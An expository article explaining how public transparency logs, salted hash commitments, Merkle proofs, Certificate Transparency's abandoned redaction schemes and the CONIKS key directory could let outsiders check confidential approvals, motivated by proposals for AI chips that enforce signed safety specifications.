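# Public logs for confidential approvals: what outsiders can still check

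## Signed approvals, public logs and hash commitments

An approval is a signed statement by an authority that others may use a given document, key, program or rule. A certification authority approves the key a website uses to prove its identity, and a phone maker approves the software its phones will load. Whoever relies on an approval usually checks the signature and little else, so a mistaken or corrupt approval works as well as a sound one until somebody notices it.

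A transparency log is a public, append-only record. Anyone can read it, and nobody can alter or remove a past entry without detection. If an approval counts only once it appears in the log, outsiders can search the log for approvals that should not exist.

Public logging works less well when outsiders are not allowed to read what the authority approved. The text may be a state secret, or it may help a reader cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The log can then list a short cryptographic fingerprint instead of the text, and how much outsiders can still check depends on what the list of fingerprints reveals. This problem already exists for court orders, blocklists and software flaws. In AI safety, it arises in proposals for computer chips to enforce rules that an authority has approved.

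### Rules that chips would enforce

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that AI chips run a program only if it comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy stated rules. They took this mechanism from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In their proposal, people write the rules as a safety specification, a precise, machine-checkable statement of what an AI system or the hardware running it must or must not do. AI systems then write the program and search for the proof. A checker tests the proof before the chip runs the program.

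The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find and easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for one proof language, MetaMath, takes only about 300 lines of Python, according to Tegmark and Omohundro. People therefore have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the AI system or its proof.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) group this with several related research programmes under the term "guaranteed safe AI". They define a guaranteed safe system as one that combines a safety specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. If the specification or the world model is wrong, the system may still do harm even though the proof is valid. They accept that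 nobody knows how to specify "harmful advice" for a general chatbot, and expect earlier success with narrow rules, such as ones that provably prevent a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens or a chip from working outside a permitted place.

Neither paper names an authority that signs specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro write of standards that society agrees on, secure hardware that can check cryptographic signatures, and higher-level rules that might fix a voting procedure for updates. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out and can enforce a ruleset. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could have the power to set that ruleset, and a chip that missed a compulsory update, due perhaps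 every three months, would stop working. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), allows rule changes only when enough stakeholders from a predetermined list authorise them. Together, these proposals describe a chip that obeys a safety specification signed by the required parties.

No such chip exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the sealed-enclosure design still needs research and development, and finds no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it starts. Some of the parts are on sale. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can report to a remote party on the software it runs. The question of logging arises whether the signed rule is a simple cap on a training run's computing power or a mathematical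 definition of harm.

### Why an authority's approvals belong in a public log

A proof of compliance shifts all the trust to the specification. An authority, or a thief with its signing keys, could sign an empty specification, which every program satisfies, or one that exempts the signer's own systems. The updates described in *Technical Options* may also change the rules for accepting later updates, so one bad approval could give someone control of all the approvals after it. The chip would enforce any of these specifications because the signatures would be valid.

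If chips also required evidence that each approval was in a public log, a bad specification would at least leave a public trace. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the technical standard for logging web certificates, describes the same pressure on the web, where issuers have to log certificates once browsers refuse unlogged ones. It explains that a log does not prevent a wrong approval but lets interested parties detect it and decide how to respond. It adds that the mechanism would work for any kind of data, given a rule for what the log accepts. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) already proposes certificates, based on audit records and transparency logs, for high-risk AI deployments.

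Outsiders can check such a log as monitors or auditors. Monitors read the entries to find approvals that should not exist. Auditors check that the operator keeps the log correctly, whether or not they can read the entries. Dalrymple and colleagues list something close to monitoring as a main benefit of their approach. They argue that outside observers and regulators can examine a concrete specification and challenge its assumptions, which they cannot do when developers specify and evaluate systems by procedures closed to the public. Their argument assumes that specifications are published, which will not always be possible.

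### Classified and hazard-revealing specifications

One reason for secrecy is classification. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that the rules for launching a nuclear weapon are now in "complex classified manuals" that military personnel carry out, and they suggest using secure hardware and exact conditions for each action instead of relying on people. A formal specification of those conditions would presumably be as secret as the manuals.

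The other is that some specifications are hazard-revealing, meaning they would help someone cause the harm they are written to prevent. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that screens requests for DNA synthesis. Its specification calls for rejecting sequences that could serve in producing pathogens or toxic chemicals. For a machine to apply it, "could serve" has to become a list, a pattern or a formula, and publishing any of these would help people identify dangerous sequences. The world model in the same example may be worse to publish, since it describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease. The guarantee depends on the world model as well as the specification, so a careful authority would commit to both in its approval.

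A public rule could require the synthesiser to reject every sequence on a secret list. Outsiders could then debate the rule, but they would have to trust the list without seeing it.

### Fixing a document without showing it

The fingerprint in the log comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters; for the three letters "abc" the value begins ba7816bf. Everyone who hashes the same file gets the same value, and changing one comma gives an unrelated value. The only known way to recover the file from its value is to try candidate files. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same value; the best general method would need about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

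An authority can use a hash to make a commitment, a short value that fixes a document's contents without revealing them. The procedure has four steps.

1. The authority completes the specification and draws a long random number, the salt.
2. It joins the salt and the specification and hashes the result: commitment = H(salt ‖ specification), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
3. It signs the commitment and sends it to the log, keeping the specification and the salt to itself.
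4. Later it may open the commitment, by publishing the specification and the salt or showing them privately to someone. That person hashes the two together and compares the result with the log entry.

A cryptographic commitment must be binding and hiding. Binding means that the authority cannot later open the commitment to a different document, because it would have to find another salt and document that produce the same hash. Hiding means that a person who sees only the commitment learns nothing about the document.

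Binding can fail if a carelessly written standard does not fix the length of the salt. The joined string "9c41unrestricted" could then be opened as the salt 9c41 with the document "unrestricted", or as the salt 9c41un with the document "restricted". A fixed salt length prevents this ambiguity.

### Why the salt matters

An unsalted hash hides a document only if nobody can guess the document's contents. Suppose an intelligence service logs the unsalted hash of an approval that consists of one agent's name. An adversary with a list of 1,000 possible agents can hash every name and look for the match in a small fraction of a second on a laptop.

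An attacker can guess a longer secret in the same way. DNA has four bases, so a sequence of 30 bases has 4^30, or about 1.15 × 10^18, possibilities. At 10^12 hashes a second, a rate that specialised hashing machines exceed, the search takes at most about 13 days. If the sequence comes from a published genome of 30,000 bases, it can start at only 29,971 places, and the attacker can check them all almost instantly.

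Formal specifications are also vulnerable to this. Many will follow a standard template in which only one number or name is secret, so an attacker who knows the template only has to try the possible values for that item.

A random 128-bit salt makes guessing impractical. For each candidate document, the attacker has to try 2^128 salts, about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take around 10^19 years at 10^12 hashes a second. Without the salt, even someone with a leaked copy of the specification cannot use the log to confirm that the copy is genuine.

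The salt must stay secret, like the document, whereas websites store password salts openly beside the hashed passwords. Each entry also needs a new salt, because two approvals of the same text with the same salt would produce identical commitments and reveal that the text was the same. If people need to look up entries by name, the log can hide them with a verifiable random function, a keyed function whose output looks random and comes with a proof that it was computed correctly.

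The salt that protects a confidential document can also stop outsiders from checking it. If the authority destroys the only copy of the salt, or says it has lost it, outsiders can never match the commitment to a document. A right to demand an opening is therefore of little use unless someone other than the authority holds a copy.

### The Merkle tree

A log could publish its whole list every day and let people compare copies. A Merkle tree does the job with far less data. It is a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, fixes every entry below it. Here is one for a log of four approvals:

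```
                 ROOT = H(AB, CD)
                 /              \
          AB = H(A, B)      CD = H(C, D)
            /     \           /     \
           A       B         C       D
           |       |         |       |
        entry 1 entry 2   entry 3 entry 4
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of the four entries, and for a confidential approval the entry is itself a commitment. AB is the hash of A and B joined, CD is the hash of C and D joined, and the root is the hash of AB and CD joined. If anyone alters entry 3, C, CD and the root all change. In the web standard, the log puts a byte with value 0 in front of an entry and a byte with value 1 in front of a pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

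An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the list is D and AB. The checker, who already has entry 3 and the root, hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log. The list grows very slowly with the size of the log, so a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A chip could do this check before accepting a specification.

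A consistency proof shows that a later log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had three entries. That root was H(AB, C), because the third entry had no partner yet. After a fourth entry is added, the operator sends C, D and AB. The auditor rebuilds the old root from AB and C, and the new root from all three hashes. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues show that a tree growing from four entries to seven needs a proof of only one hash, because the old tree is the left branch of the new one.

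The log operator signs each root. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents the log software Trillian, this signature commits the operator and makes later misbehaviour undeniable. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. To guard against this, independent cosigners sign each new root only after checking that it extends the last one they saw.

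Neither kind of proof requires anyone to see the documents, so an auditor can check a log of commitments as thoroughly as a readable log. But a monitor cannot search a log of commitments for approvals that should not exist, because that requires reading them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof might restore part of the monitor's work. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that feel alike, and a friend wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which is which. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can see the difference is right every time, while a bluffer is right half the time and has less than a one in a million chance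 of being right 20 times in a row. The colour-blind person is convinced but still does not know which ball is red. Modern systems replace the rounds with a single file that anyone can check, and the statement can be about a commitment: "I know a document and a salt that hash to this log entry, and the document has a certain property." It is harder to say whether useful properties of a safety specification can be proved this way, because that depends on what the public requirement says.

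### What a logged hash proves

Even without such a proof, a commitment in a well-kept log establishes that the document existed by the date of the first root that covers it. That date is as reliable as the clocks of the operator and the cosigners. If anyone has altered the document since, the change will show when the authority opens the commitment. Outsiders can also count the approvals.

The number of entries in a public log can help outsiders detect selective disclosure. Suppose a forecaster commits to a prediction of ten coin tosses and later opens a correct one. Without a log this proves nothing, because the forecaster may have made 1,024 commitments, one for each possible outcome, and opened only the correct one. A public log would show the other 1,023. Similarly, an authority that prepared a strict specification for reviewers and a lax one for the chips would have to log the lax one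 too, provided that each chip hashed the text it was about to enforce and checked the log for that exact commitment. The count can still mislead, because one entry may bundle fifty specifications and an authority may add dummy entries to hide how busy it is.

Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a specification from its logged hash. The specification may be careless or may contain the exemption that the log was supposed to expose. The committed document may not even be a specification, since a commitment to a blank page looks the same as a commitment to a thousand pages of careful logic. The hash becomes evidence about the contents only when someone opens the commitment and reads the document, or when the authority supplies a proof about the text.

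Two logs with identical cryptography can give outsiders very different powers, depending on what surrounds the hash. The answers to five questions show how such logs differ.

- What is hidden? It may be the whole document, a list inside a public rule, the name of the person it concerns, or the fact that an approval exists.
- From whom? A text that the public cannot see may be open to a court, a foreign government or a named reviewer, an identified outsider who reads it under secrecy and may publish a verdict.
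- What can outsiders still check? Sometimes this is only that the log grows correctly, and sometimes each person can inspect the entries that concern them.
- Who can force an opening? If only the authority can decide to open a commitment, the documents it would least like to show are the ones most likely to stay closed.
- What have outsiders actually caught? An empty record may mean that the authority behaves well, or that nobody outside was able to look.

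## Certificate Transparency: public hostnames and the abandoned plan to redact them

The public logs of web certificates show every entry in full. Some website owners wanted to hide part of their entries, and engineers designed several ways to do it before the plan lapsed. This history is relevant to confidential approvals because researchers measured the downsides of full publication, and both sides of the debate described in detail what outsiders would lose if part of each entry were hidden.

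### What a certificate contains and why browsers want it logged

In a web certificate, a certification authority states that a public key belongs to one or more hostnames, such as www.example.com. The certificate also includes the authority's name, a serial number, the dates between which it is valid and sometimes the name of the organisation that requested it. A browser connecting to the site checks that the certificate traces back to an authority it trusts and that the hostname matches.

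Browsers trust many authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site. *Certifiably Vulnerable* (Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known failure. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and obtained a certificate for Google's sites, which made it possible to intercept traffic to them. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company closed. Google began Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs, in 2013.

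Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to a log. The log returns a signed promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours, and the authority normally includes this promise in the finished certificate. Chrome has required evidence of logging for all new certificates since April 2018, and Apple and Microsoft adopted similar rules. A domain owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Facebook did this in 2016 and, within an hour, found certificates that covered some of its subdomains along with names outside its control.

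Websites such as crt.sh index the logs, so anyone can type in a company's domain and get a list of the hostnames in its certificates. A hostname consists of labels separated by dots. In payroll.example.com, the registered domain example.com is public anyway, but the owner chose the label "payroll", perhaps for a server that only staff can reach.

### What the names revealed

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, extracted every hostname from the logs as of late April 2018. Many labels showed what a server was for. The label "autodiscover" indicates a Microsoft Exchange mail server, "owncloud" and "citrix" are product names, and "dev" and "staging" mark development versions of a site. About 8.7 million names contained "webdisk" and 8.2 million contained "cpanel", and both labels point to management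 pages where an attacker could try passwords.

The logged names also helped in guessing names that were not in the logs. Scheitle and colleagues generated 210.7 million candidates by putting common labels in front of registered domains where similar sites used them. After they discounted domains that answer to every name, 18.8 million of the candidates turned out to exist, and a large public collection of hostnames contained only 1.1 million of these. Published entries can therefore make unpublished ones easier to guess when both follow the same pattern, as safety specifications written from a common template would.

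To find out who was reading the logs, the same team obtained certificates for 11 decoy hostnames. Each had an unguessable, random 12-character label that the team disclosed only through the logs. Strangers first looked up each name between 73 seconds and about three minutes after it was logged. The first web connections came after 59 minutes to 19 days. One machine, on a network with a reputation for ignoring complaints, tried 30 different ports, the numbered channels on which a server offers its services.

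Strangers responded faster when Pletinckx and colleagues ran a similar experiment for 200 days in 2021, adding a control group of sites whose certificates stayed out of the logs. The first lookup came after 23 seconds and the first web request after 84 seconds. Logged and unlogged sites differed most clearly on IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which has too many addresses for anyone to try them all. The 2018 decoys had attracted no IPv6 scanning, but this time the logged site received about 2,700 packets over IPv6 and the unlogged one received none.

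In *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran decoy networks in a southern Asian internet provider's unused address space from July 2023 to April 2024. When they obtained certificates for names in one of these networks, traffic to it rose about tenfold but came from about the same number of networks. The SANS Internet Storm Center described the same effect on an ordinary new site in August 2023, which a scanner probed almost as soon as it had a certificate.

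These studies measured attention, not harm. Pletinckx and colleagues called the extra traffic fairly mild, and they found that newly deployed sites were no more likely to run software with known flaws than sites that had just renewed a certificate. Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis raise a different problem in *Uninvited Guests*: the logs reveal sites that might otherwise have stayed hidden. An owner who relies on a hostname being unknown should assume that it will be discovered within seconds of the certificate being logged.

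### Three ways to hide a label

In their draft standard *Certificate Transparency*, Stradling and Messeri (2017) proposed three mechanisms for redacting domain labels. They reasoned that people who search for suspect certificates mainly need the registered domain, so logging private labels was a "potentially unnecessary privacy leak".

The simplest way to hide a hostname is to use a wildcard certificate. A certificate for *.example.com covers topsecret.example.com without naming it. The asterisk can replace only the leftmost label, so it cannot hide "secret" in top.secret.example.com. The rules also forbid wildcards in some types of certificate, such as those that require extended checks on the owner's identity.

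The second mechanism logs an intermediate certificate, which can issue further certificates, in place of the certificates issued under it. The authority restricts the intermediate to certain names, such as those under example.com. The intermediate must carry a marker saying that its certificates may go unlogged, list the domains it may issue certificates for and exclude all IP addresses. A browser that receives a log's promise checks it against the site's own certificate and then against any suitable intermediate above it. Outsiders can see that somebody may issue certificates under example.com, but not how many exist.

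The third mechanism hides individual labels and covers every case, at the price of much more complicated software. The authority replaces each private label with a question mark and an encoded hash:

REDACT(label) = "?" ‖ BASE32(index ‖ H(keyid_len ‖ keyid ‖ label_len ‖ label))

Here H is a hash function, "index" is a byte that identifies it, "keyid" identifies the certificate's public key, and BASE32 encodes the result as letters and digits. The two length fields fix the boundary between the key identifier and the label, which prevents the kind of ambiguity that a variable-length salt allows. The procedure has four steps.

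1. The authority puts the redacted names, and not the real ones, in the precertificate and sends it to the log.
2. The log signs its promise for the redacted version.
3. The finished certificate, which the owner installs on its server, contains both the real and the redacted names.
4. The browser hashes each real label and compares it with the redacted label in the same position. If all of them match, it removes the real names, which gives it the version that the log signed, and checks the log's promise against that.

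This formula has no secret salt. The key identifier makes the same label look different under different keys, but it is in the public entry, so a guesser can use it too. One popular hacking tool comes with a list of about 101,000 labels to try. Stradling and Messeri accepted that a predictable label would get only "a thin layer of obfuscation". They left out the salt so that the rightful owner could hash the labels it knew and see which ones matched. Because a guesser can do the same, Stradling and Messeri's draft left open a switch to a proposal by Andrew Ayer, in which the certificate would carry a random salt that did not appear in the log.

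### A salted scheme for private subdomains

*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) describes a design with a proper commitment. Messeri, a Google engineer, had also co-written the redaction draft. Suppose the owner of example.com wants a certificate for secret.example.com.

1. The owner draws a random value r and computes a commitment C to the label "secret".
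2. It sends the label, r and C to the authority, which checks that C is correct.
3. The authority sends the log a precertificate that contains only example.com and C. The log records them and signs its promise.
4. The authority puts the full hostname and r into the finished certificate.
5. A visitor's browser uses the label and r to open C, and accepts the certificate only if the label matches.

Someone who reads the log learns that a certificate exists somewhere under example.com. Because the commitment is binding, the authority cannot reuse the log's promise for another hostname. An owner that requested 40 private certificates and finds 41 in the log knows that one of them should not exist, and can identify which one if it kept a list of its own commitments.

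The design works because the person who wants secrecy is also the main victim of a wrong approval and knows how many certificates to expect. But with a confidential safety specification, the authority that wants secrecy is the party outsiders want to check, and nobody outside knows how many specifications it should have approved.

Eskandarian and colleagues also proposed a way to report a log that has left out a certificate it promised to include. Normally the browser would have to reveal the certificate, which shows what site the user visited and may expose a private hostname. With their zero-knowledge proof, the browser instead proves that it holds a signed promise dated between two neighbouring log entries, without showing the promise or the neighbours. If the log keeps its entries in order of time, the certificate must be missing, because it would otherwise be between them. Their prototype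 on an ordinary laptop took about five seconds to make the proof and a little over two to check it, and the proof was 333 kilobytes. Logs would have to publish extra signatures to support it. An auditor could use the same idea to show that a log had dropped a confidential approval without revealing which one, though the operator would then have little information to help find the fault.

### The dispute over redaction

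Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a wiki page from the time when Chrome was the only browser that checked for logging, collects the arguments for and against redaction. Companies wanted it mostly to hide the layout of their internal networks. Opponents replied that this was security through obscurity and that hostnames leak in other ways. The page also records the fair point that searching a log for hostnames is much easier than finding them in those other ways. Wildcard certificates were the obvious substitute, but companies said that many identical-looking ones would be hard to track. The reply was that software can tell them apart by serial number.

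Another reason for redaction was that competitors could read the name of an unreleased product in the logs before its launch. Opponents suggested using a wildcard certificate until the announcement, and pointed out that redaction would often fail to solve this problem. If a company launches a product at a new domain of its own, the label to hide is the registered domain, and an entry reading "?.com" would give monitors almost no information. Under the draft by Stradling and Messeri, monitors were to treat such entries as suspicious and browsers could reject them.

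Makers of connected devices also worried that the logs would show how many units they had shipped. Redaction does not help, because it hides labels but not the number of certificates. A log of commitments likewise hides the contents of its entries but not how many there are.

Opponents of redaction asked what a domain owner should do on finding a redacted certificate that it did not request. The owner needs the full certificate to know which of its servers is at risk, and the authority may be unable or unwilling to provide it. Supporters proposed that each authority run a public process through which a verified owner could ask for the details and request revocation, and the original applicant could object. They added that an owner who finds an unfamiliar certificate in a readable log needs a process too. But an attacker who obtained the certificate could use the right to object to block the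 owner, and without that right, someone with a false or disputed claim to the domain could force the authority to reveal private names. This problem seems the strongest argument on the page, and it applies to any log with hidden entries, since someone has to decide who may demand to see them.

A related worry was that companies would redact by habit, and that some authorities would redact everything by default. Supporters answered that only a few labels would disappear and that monitors could still detect nearly all breaches of the issuing rules from the remaining fields. Opponents gave examples of what monitors would miss:

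- An entry for "?.example.com" might be a fraudulent certificate for www.example.com or an unannounced product, and an outsider could not tell which.
- Some authorities had issued certificates for malformed hostnames containing spaces or illegal characters. Outsiders found them by reading the names, and would not have found them behind a hash.
- A fraudster could hide a label such as "login-phishing-page".

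Measurements by Scheitle and colleagues suggest that the last of these mattered. They found about 126,000 likely phishing names in the logs, including paypal.com-account-security.money. The registered domain there is com-account-security.money, so redaction could have hidden "paypal", the label that reveals the fraud.

Redaction could not keep a name secret for long. The server gives the full certificate to every visitor, and anyone who has it can submit it to a log, which can never remove it. Mozilla noted that crt.sh already listed redacted entries whose full certificates had become public. The scheme of Eskandarian and colleagues has the same weakness, because each visitor receives the label and the random value. A chip that enforces a confidential specification would also need the text in some form, so the text would stay secret only if the chip's owner could not extract it.

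### How it ended and what organisations do instead

The draft for version 2 of the logging standard originally included the redaction mechanisms, but its editors removed them. Stradling and Messeri's separate redaction draft expired in July 2017 without becoming a standard. Symantec, then a major certificate authority, ran a log called Deneb to hide subdomains, but it later closed. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, by Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, reports that version 2, the standard by Laurie and colleagues, has not been adopted. Chrome's logging requirement took effect in 2018, and public logs have shown full hostnames ever since.

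Organisations that want to keep hostnames private use one of three workarounds. Many use wildcard certificates, which hide the label, but anyone who steals the key can impersonate every host the wildcard covers. Others run a private certificate authority and install its root certificate on their own computers, because browsers do not require logging for certificates from such roots. Eskandarian and colleagues warned that this is burdensome to set up, and that an attacker who breaks into the private authority can read all the traffic that depends on it. The third workaround is a browser setting, and when Mozilla wrote its summary, Chrome already let administrators switch off the logging requirement for chosen domains or authorities on the computers they managed.

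Software-signing systems leave private projects out of their public logs. When GitHub signs a record of how it built a program from a public repository, it writes the record to the public log of Sigstore, a free software-signing service. For private repositories, it uses its own copy of Sigstore, which has no transparency log. The Go programming language's tools check downloaded packages against a public log of hashes, but skip the log for private packages that developers list in a setting called GOPRIVATE. This avoids sending the names of private packages to a public service, but outsiders don't get the count and dates that a log of commitments would give them.

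Exemptions like these do limited damage because they apply mainly to people inside the organisation, who accepted the arrangement or whose employer did. But a confidential safety specification would affect people who had no part in approving it. If chips accepted unlogged specifications from exempt authorities, an authority could use the exemption for its most questionable approvals.

### A finding that depended on readable entries

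Full publication also let outsiders find a problem that the logs were not designed to reveal. A certificate is safe only while its owner keeps the matching private key secret, and developers often publish private keys by accident. A leaked key does not identify its owner, so Ferry and colleagues, at the security company GitGuardian and at Google, used certificate logs to find out whose keys had leaked.

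Researchers started in July 2025 with 945,560 private keys leaked in public code on GitHub and in software packages on Docker Hub. They computed the hash of each corresponding public key and compared it with the public-key hashes in Google's archive of the logs. This matched 42,690 keys to 139,767 certificates. On 12 September 2025, 2,622 of the keys still belonged to a valid certificate, so a thief able to intercept a site's traffic could have impersonated the site. According to GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed*, more than 900 of these certificates were in use protecting organisations that included Fortune 500 companies.

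The owners and authorities had mostly not noticed. The team found only 80 revoked certificates, and the authorities had recorded a compromised key as the reason for three of them. The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 organisations and received 54 answers, so they asked nine authorities to revoke 2,193 certificates. By January 2026, authorities had revoked the certificates for 484 of the 2,622 keys, and the certificates for another 1,534 had expired, but those for at least 84 were still valid.

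For the matching, the team kept only a few fields from each certificate: its fingerprint, public key hash, start and end dates, and common name, which is usually a hostname. They also used the issuing authority's name when they asked for revocation. Redacting private labels would have hidden very little of this.

| Part of the certificate | What Ferry and colleagues used it for | Hidden by label redaction? |
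|---|---|---|
| Public key | Matching the certificate to a leaked private key | No |
| Start and end dates | Finding certificates that were still valid | No |
| Common name | Testing the live site and finding its owner | Private labels only |
| Issuing authority | Asking for revocation | No |

The wildcard certificates in the sample, 1,189 of the 2,622 cases, confirm this. The researchers matched them even though the entries did not show the individual hostnames.

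A log containing only a salted hash of each certificate would have prevented the study. The researchers could still have computed a public key from each leaked private key, but they could not have reproduced the log entry without the salt and the rest of the certificate. An unsalted hash of the public key alone would have been enough for matching and safe to publish, since nobody can guess a properly generated key. Designers can therefore choose which fields to hide. A log of confidential approvals could show the signer, the dates and the type of hardware while publishing only a cryptographic commitment to the text.

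## CONIKS: an auditable directory that hides its names and keys

As on the web, a false approval in a messaging service can expose a user's traffic, but a messaging service cannot publish a list of its users. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a directory of encryption keys that outsiders can check without seeing that list.

### How a provider could hand out a false key

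End-to-end encryption is meant to let only the sender and the recipient read a message. To encrypt a message to Bob, Alice's phone needs his public key, which it gets from a directory run by the messaging provider. If the provider sends its own key instead, it can read Alice's message, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and pass it on, and neither of them will notice. A hacker who broke into the directory could do the same, and a government could order the provider to do it. By 2015, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage both offered end-to-end encryption and relied on such a directory.

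Users can compare keys by hand, but several studies found this too cumbersome and error-prone for most people, according to Freedom to Tinker (2016), a technology policy blog from Princeton. A public log like the one for web certificates would expose false keys, but it would also publish everyone's username. Someone would also have to monitor the log, and Melara and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of email providers and communication apps, most of them too small to attract an independent monitor.

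CONIKS makes sure that everyone who asks for Bob's key gets the same answer, including Bob's own phone, which has the correct key to compare it with. It doesn't try to prove that a key belongs to Bob, because no software can check that automatically.

### Giving each user a secret position

The directory is a Merkle prefix tree, in which each entry has a fixed position. Every user has an index, a string of bits that gives directions from the root: 0 means left and 1 means right. A user's entry sits at the first point on this path that no other user shares. Indices in the real system are 256 bits long. Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh, in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, use a small example with three-bit indices, in which Alice has 010, Bob 011, Charlie 101 and Mary 110. Their tree looks like this:

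```
                     ROOT
                  0 /    \ 1
                 P          Q
              0 / \ 1    0 / \ 1
          empty    R  Charlie  Mary
                0 / \ 1
             Alice   Bob
```

Alice and Bob share the path 01, so they separate only at the third level. Charlie and Mary need just two bits.

A plain hash of the username would not do as an index, because a proof about one entry includes some information about its neighbours, and an attacker could find their names by guessing. CONIKS therefore uses a private index:

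i = h(sign_K(u))

The provider computes a username's index by signing the name with its secret key and hashing the signature. Only the provider can produce the signature, and without it nobody can work out where a name belongs. Anyone who receives the signature can check it with the provider's public key and hash it to get the index.

The signature scheme must be deterministic, meaning that each name has only one valid signature. Many common schemes mix in a fresh random number, so signing "bob" twice gives two valid signatures and therefore two indices. A dishonest provider could put Bob's real key at one index and a false key at the other, then show Bob the first and Alice the second. Both proofs would lead to the same root, so Bob and Alice could not detect the deception by comparing roots.

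The scheme itself has to rule out a second signature, because outsiders cannot check the provider's promise to derive the random number in a fixed way.

### The leaf and the signed root

At Bob's position the tree holds a hash of several things joined together:

leaf = H(k_leaf ‖ k_n ‖ i ‖ ℓ ‖ commit(name ‖ key))

Here k_leaf is a constant that marks the node as a leaf, k_n is a random number for the whole tree, i is the index and ℓ is the depth. The last item is a salted commitment to Bob's name and key. Without the salt, someone who knew Bob's index and had a copy of an old key could test whether he still used it. The commitment includes the name because a provider that chose its signing key maliciously might find two usernames with the same index. The formula for an empty node uses a different constant and has no commitment.

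The provider updates the tree at regular intervals called epochs, perhaps once an hour, and signs the new root:

signed root = Sign(t ‖ t_prev ‖ root ‖ H(previous signed root) ‖ P)

The numbers t and t_prev identify the current and previous epochs. P lists the provider's security policies, which can include the public key for checking indices. Because each signed root contains a hash of the one before, a provider that shows two people different roots has to maintain two separate histories forever. If either person later sees a root from the other history, the hashes will not match.

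New users don't have to wait for the next epoch because the provider signs a temporary promise to add their key, much as a certificate log does. The users' software later checks that the provider kept the promise.

### A lookup on the small tree

Suppose Mary wants to write to Bob. The provider sends her Bob's key, the salt, its signature on "bob", the signed root and three hashes: Alice's leaf, the empty node and Q. Mary's phone then does the following.

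1. It checks the signature on "bob" and hashes it. The result is 011, so Bob's entry has to be left, then right, then right.
2. It recomputes the commitment from Bob's name, key and salt, and uses it with the index 011 and the depth 3 to compute Bob's leaf.
3. It combines Alice's leaf with Bob's to get R.
4. It combines the empty node with R to get P, and P with Q to get the root.
5. It compares this root with the signed one.

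If the provider sends a false key that is not in the tree, step 2 gives a different leaf and step 5 fails. If the false key is in the tree, Mary's check succeeds, but Bob's phone will find the false key when it next looks up his name. Mary learns that somebody occupies the position next to Bob, but not who.

The provider must also be able to prove that a name is absent. Otherwise, it could claim that Bob had never registered, and Mary's app might fall back on a weaker way of getting his key. Suppose Dave's index would be 001. The provider shows the empty node at 00 and the hashes that link it to the root. Dave's entry would have to be below that node, so he is not in the directory. If Erin's index would be 100, her path leads to Charlie's leaf. The provider reveals that leaf's index, 101, and its unopened commitment. If Erin were registered, Charlie's leaf would be further down the tree,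 so she is not in the directory either.

The second kind of proof gives the asker Charlie's complete index. If that index were a plain hash of "charlie", the asker could confirm the name by guessing it and hashing the guess, so indices have to be private.

### Verifiable random functions

The private index is a simple case of a verifiable random function (VRF), a keyed function whose output comes with a proof that it is correct. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, a specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes a further property called uniqueness, which means that each input has only one provable output.

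One version in the specification works almost exactly like the CONIKS index. Its proof is a deterministic RSA signature, and its output is the hash of that signature. But Goldberg and colleagues warn that its uniqueness holds only if the key is generated honestly. In a key directory, the provider that users want to check also generates the key, so it should use a version that stays unique even with a maliciously generated key. The same would apply to an authority that ran its own log of approvals.

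Another version uses powers in a group where it is hard to recover an exponent. The provider's secret is a number k, and its public key is G = g^k for a fixed g. To process a name u, it hashes u to a group element h and outputs v = h^k. It then has to prove that G and v contain the same exponent without revealing it:

1. The provider picks a random r and computes s = H(u, g^r, h^r) and t = r − sk.
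2. It sends v, s and t.
3. The checker computes g^t·G^s and h^t·v^s. With an honest provider these equal g^r and h^r, because the terms in sk cancel.
4. The checker hashes u with these two values and accepts if the result is s.

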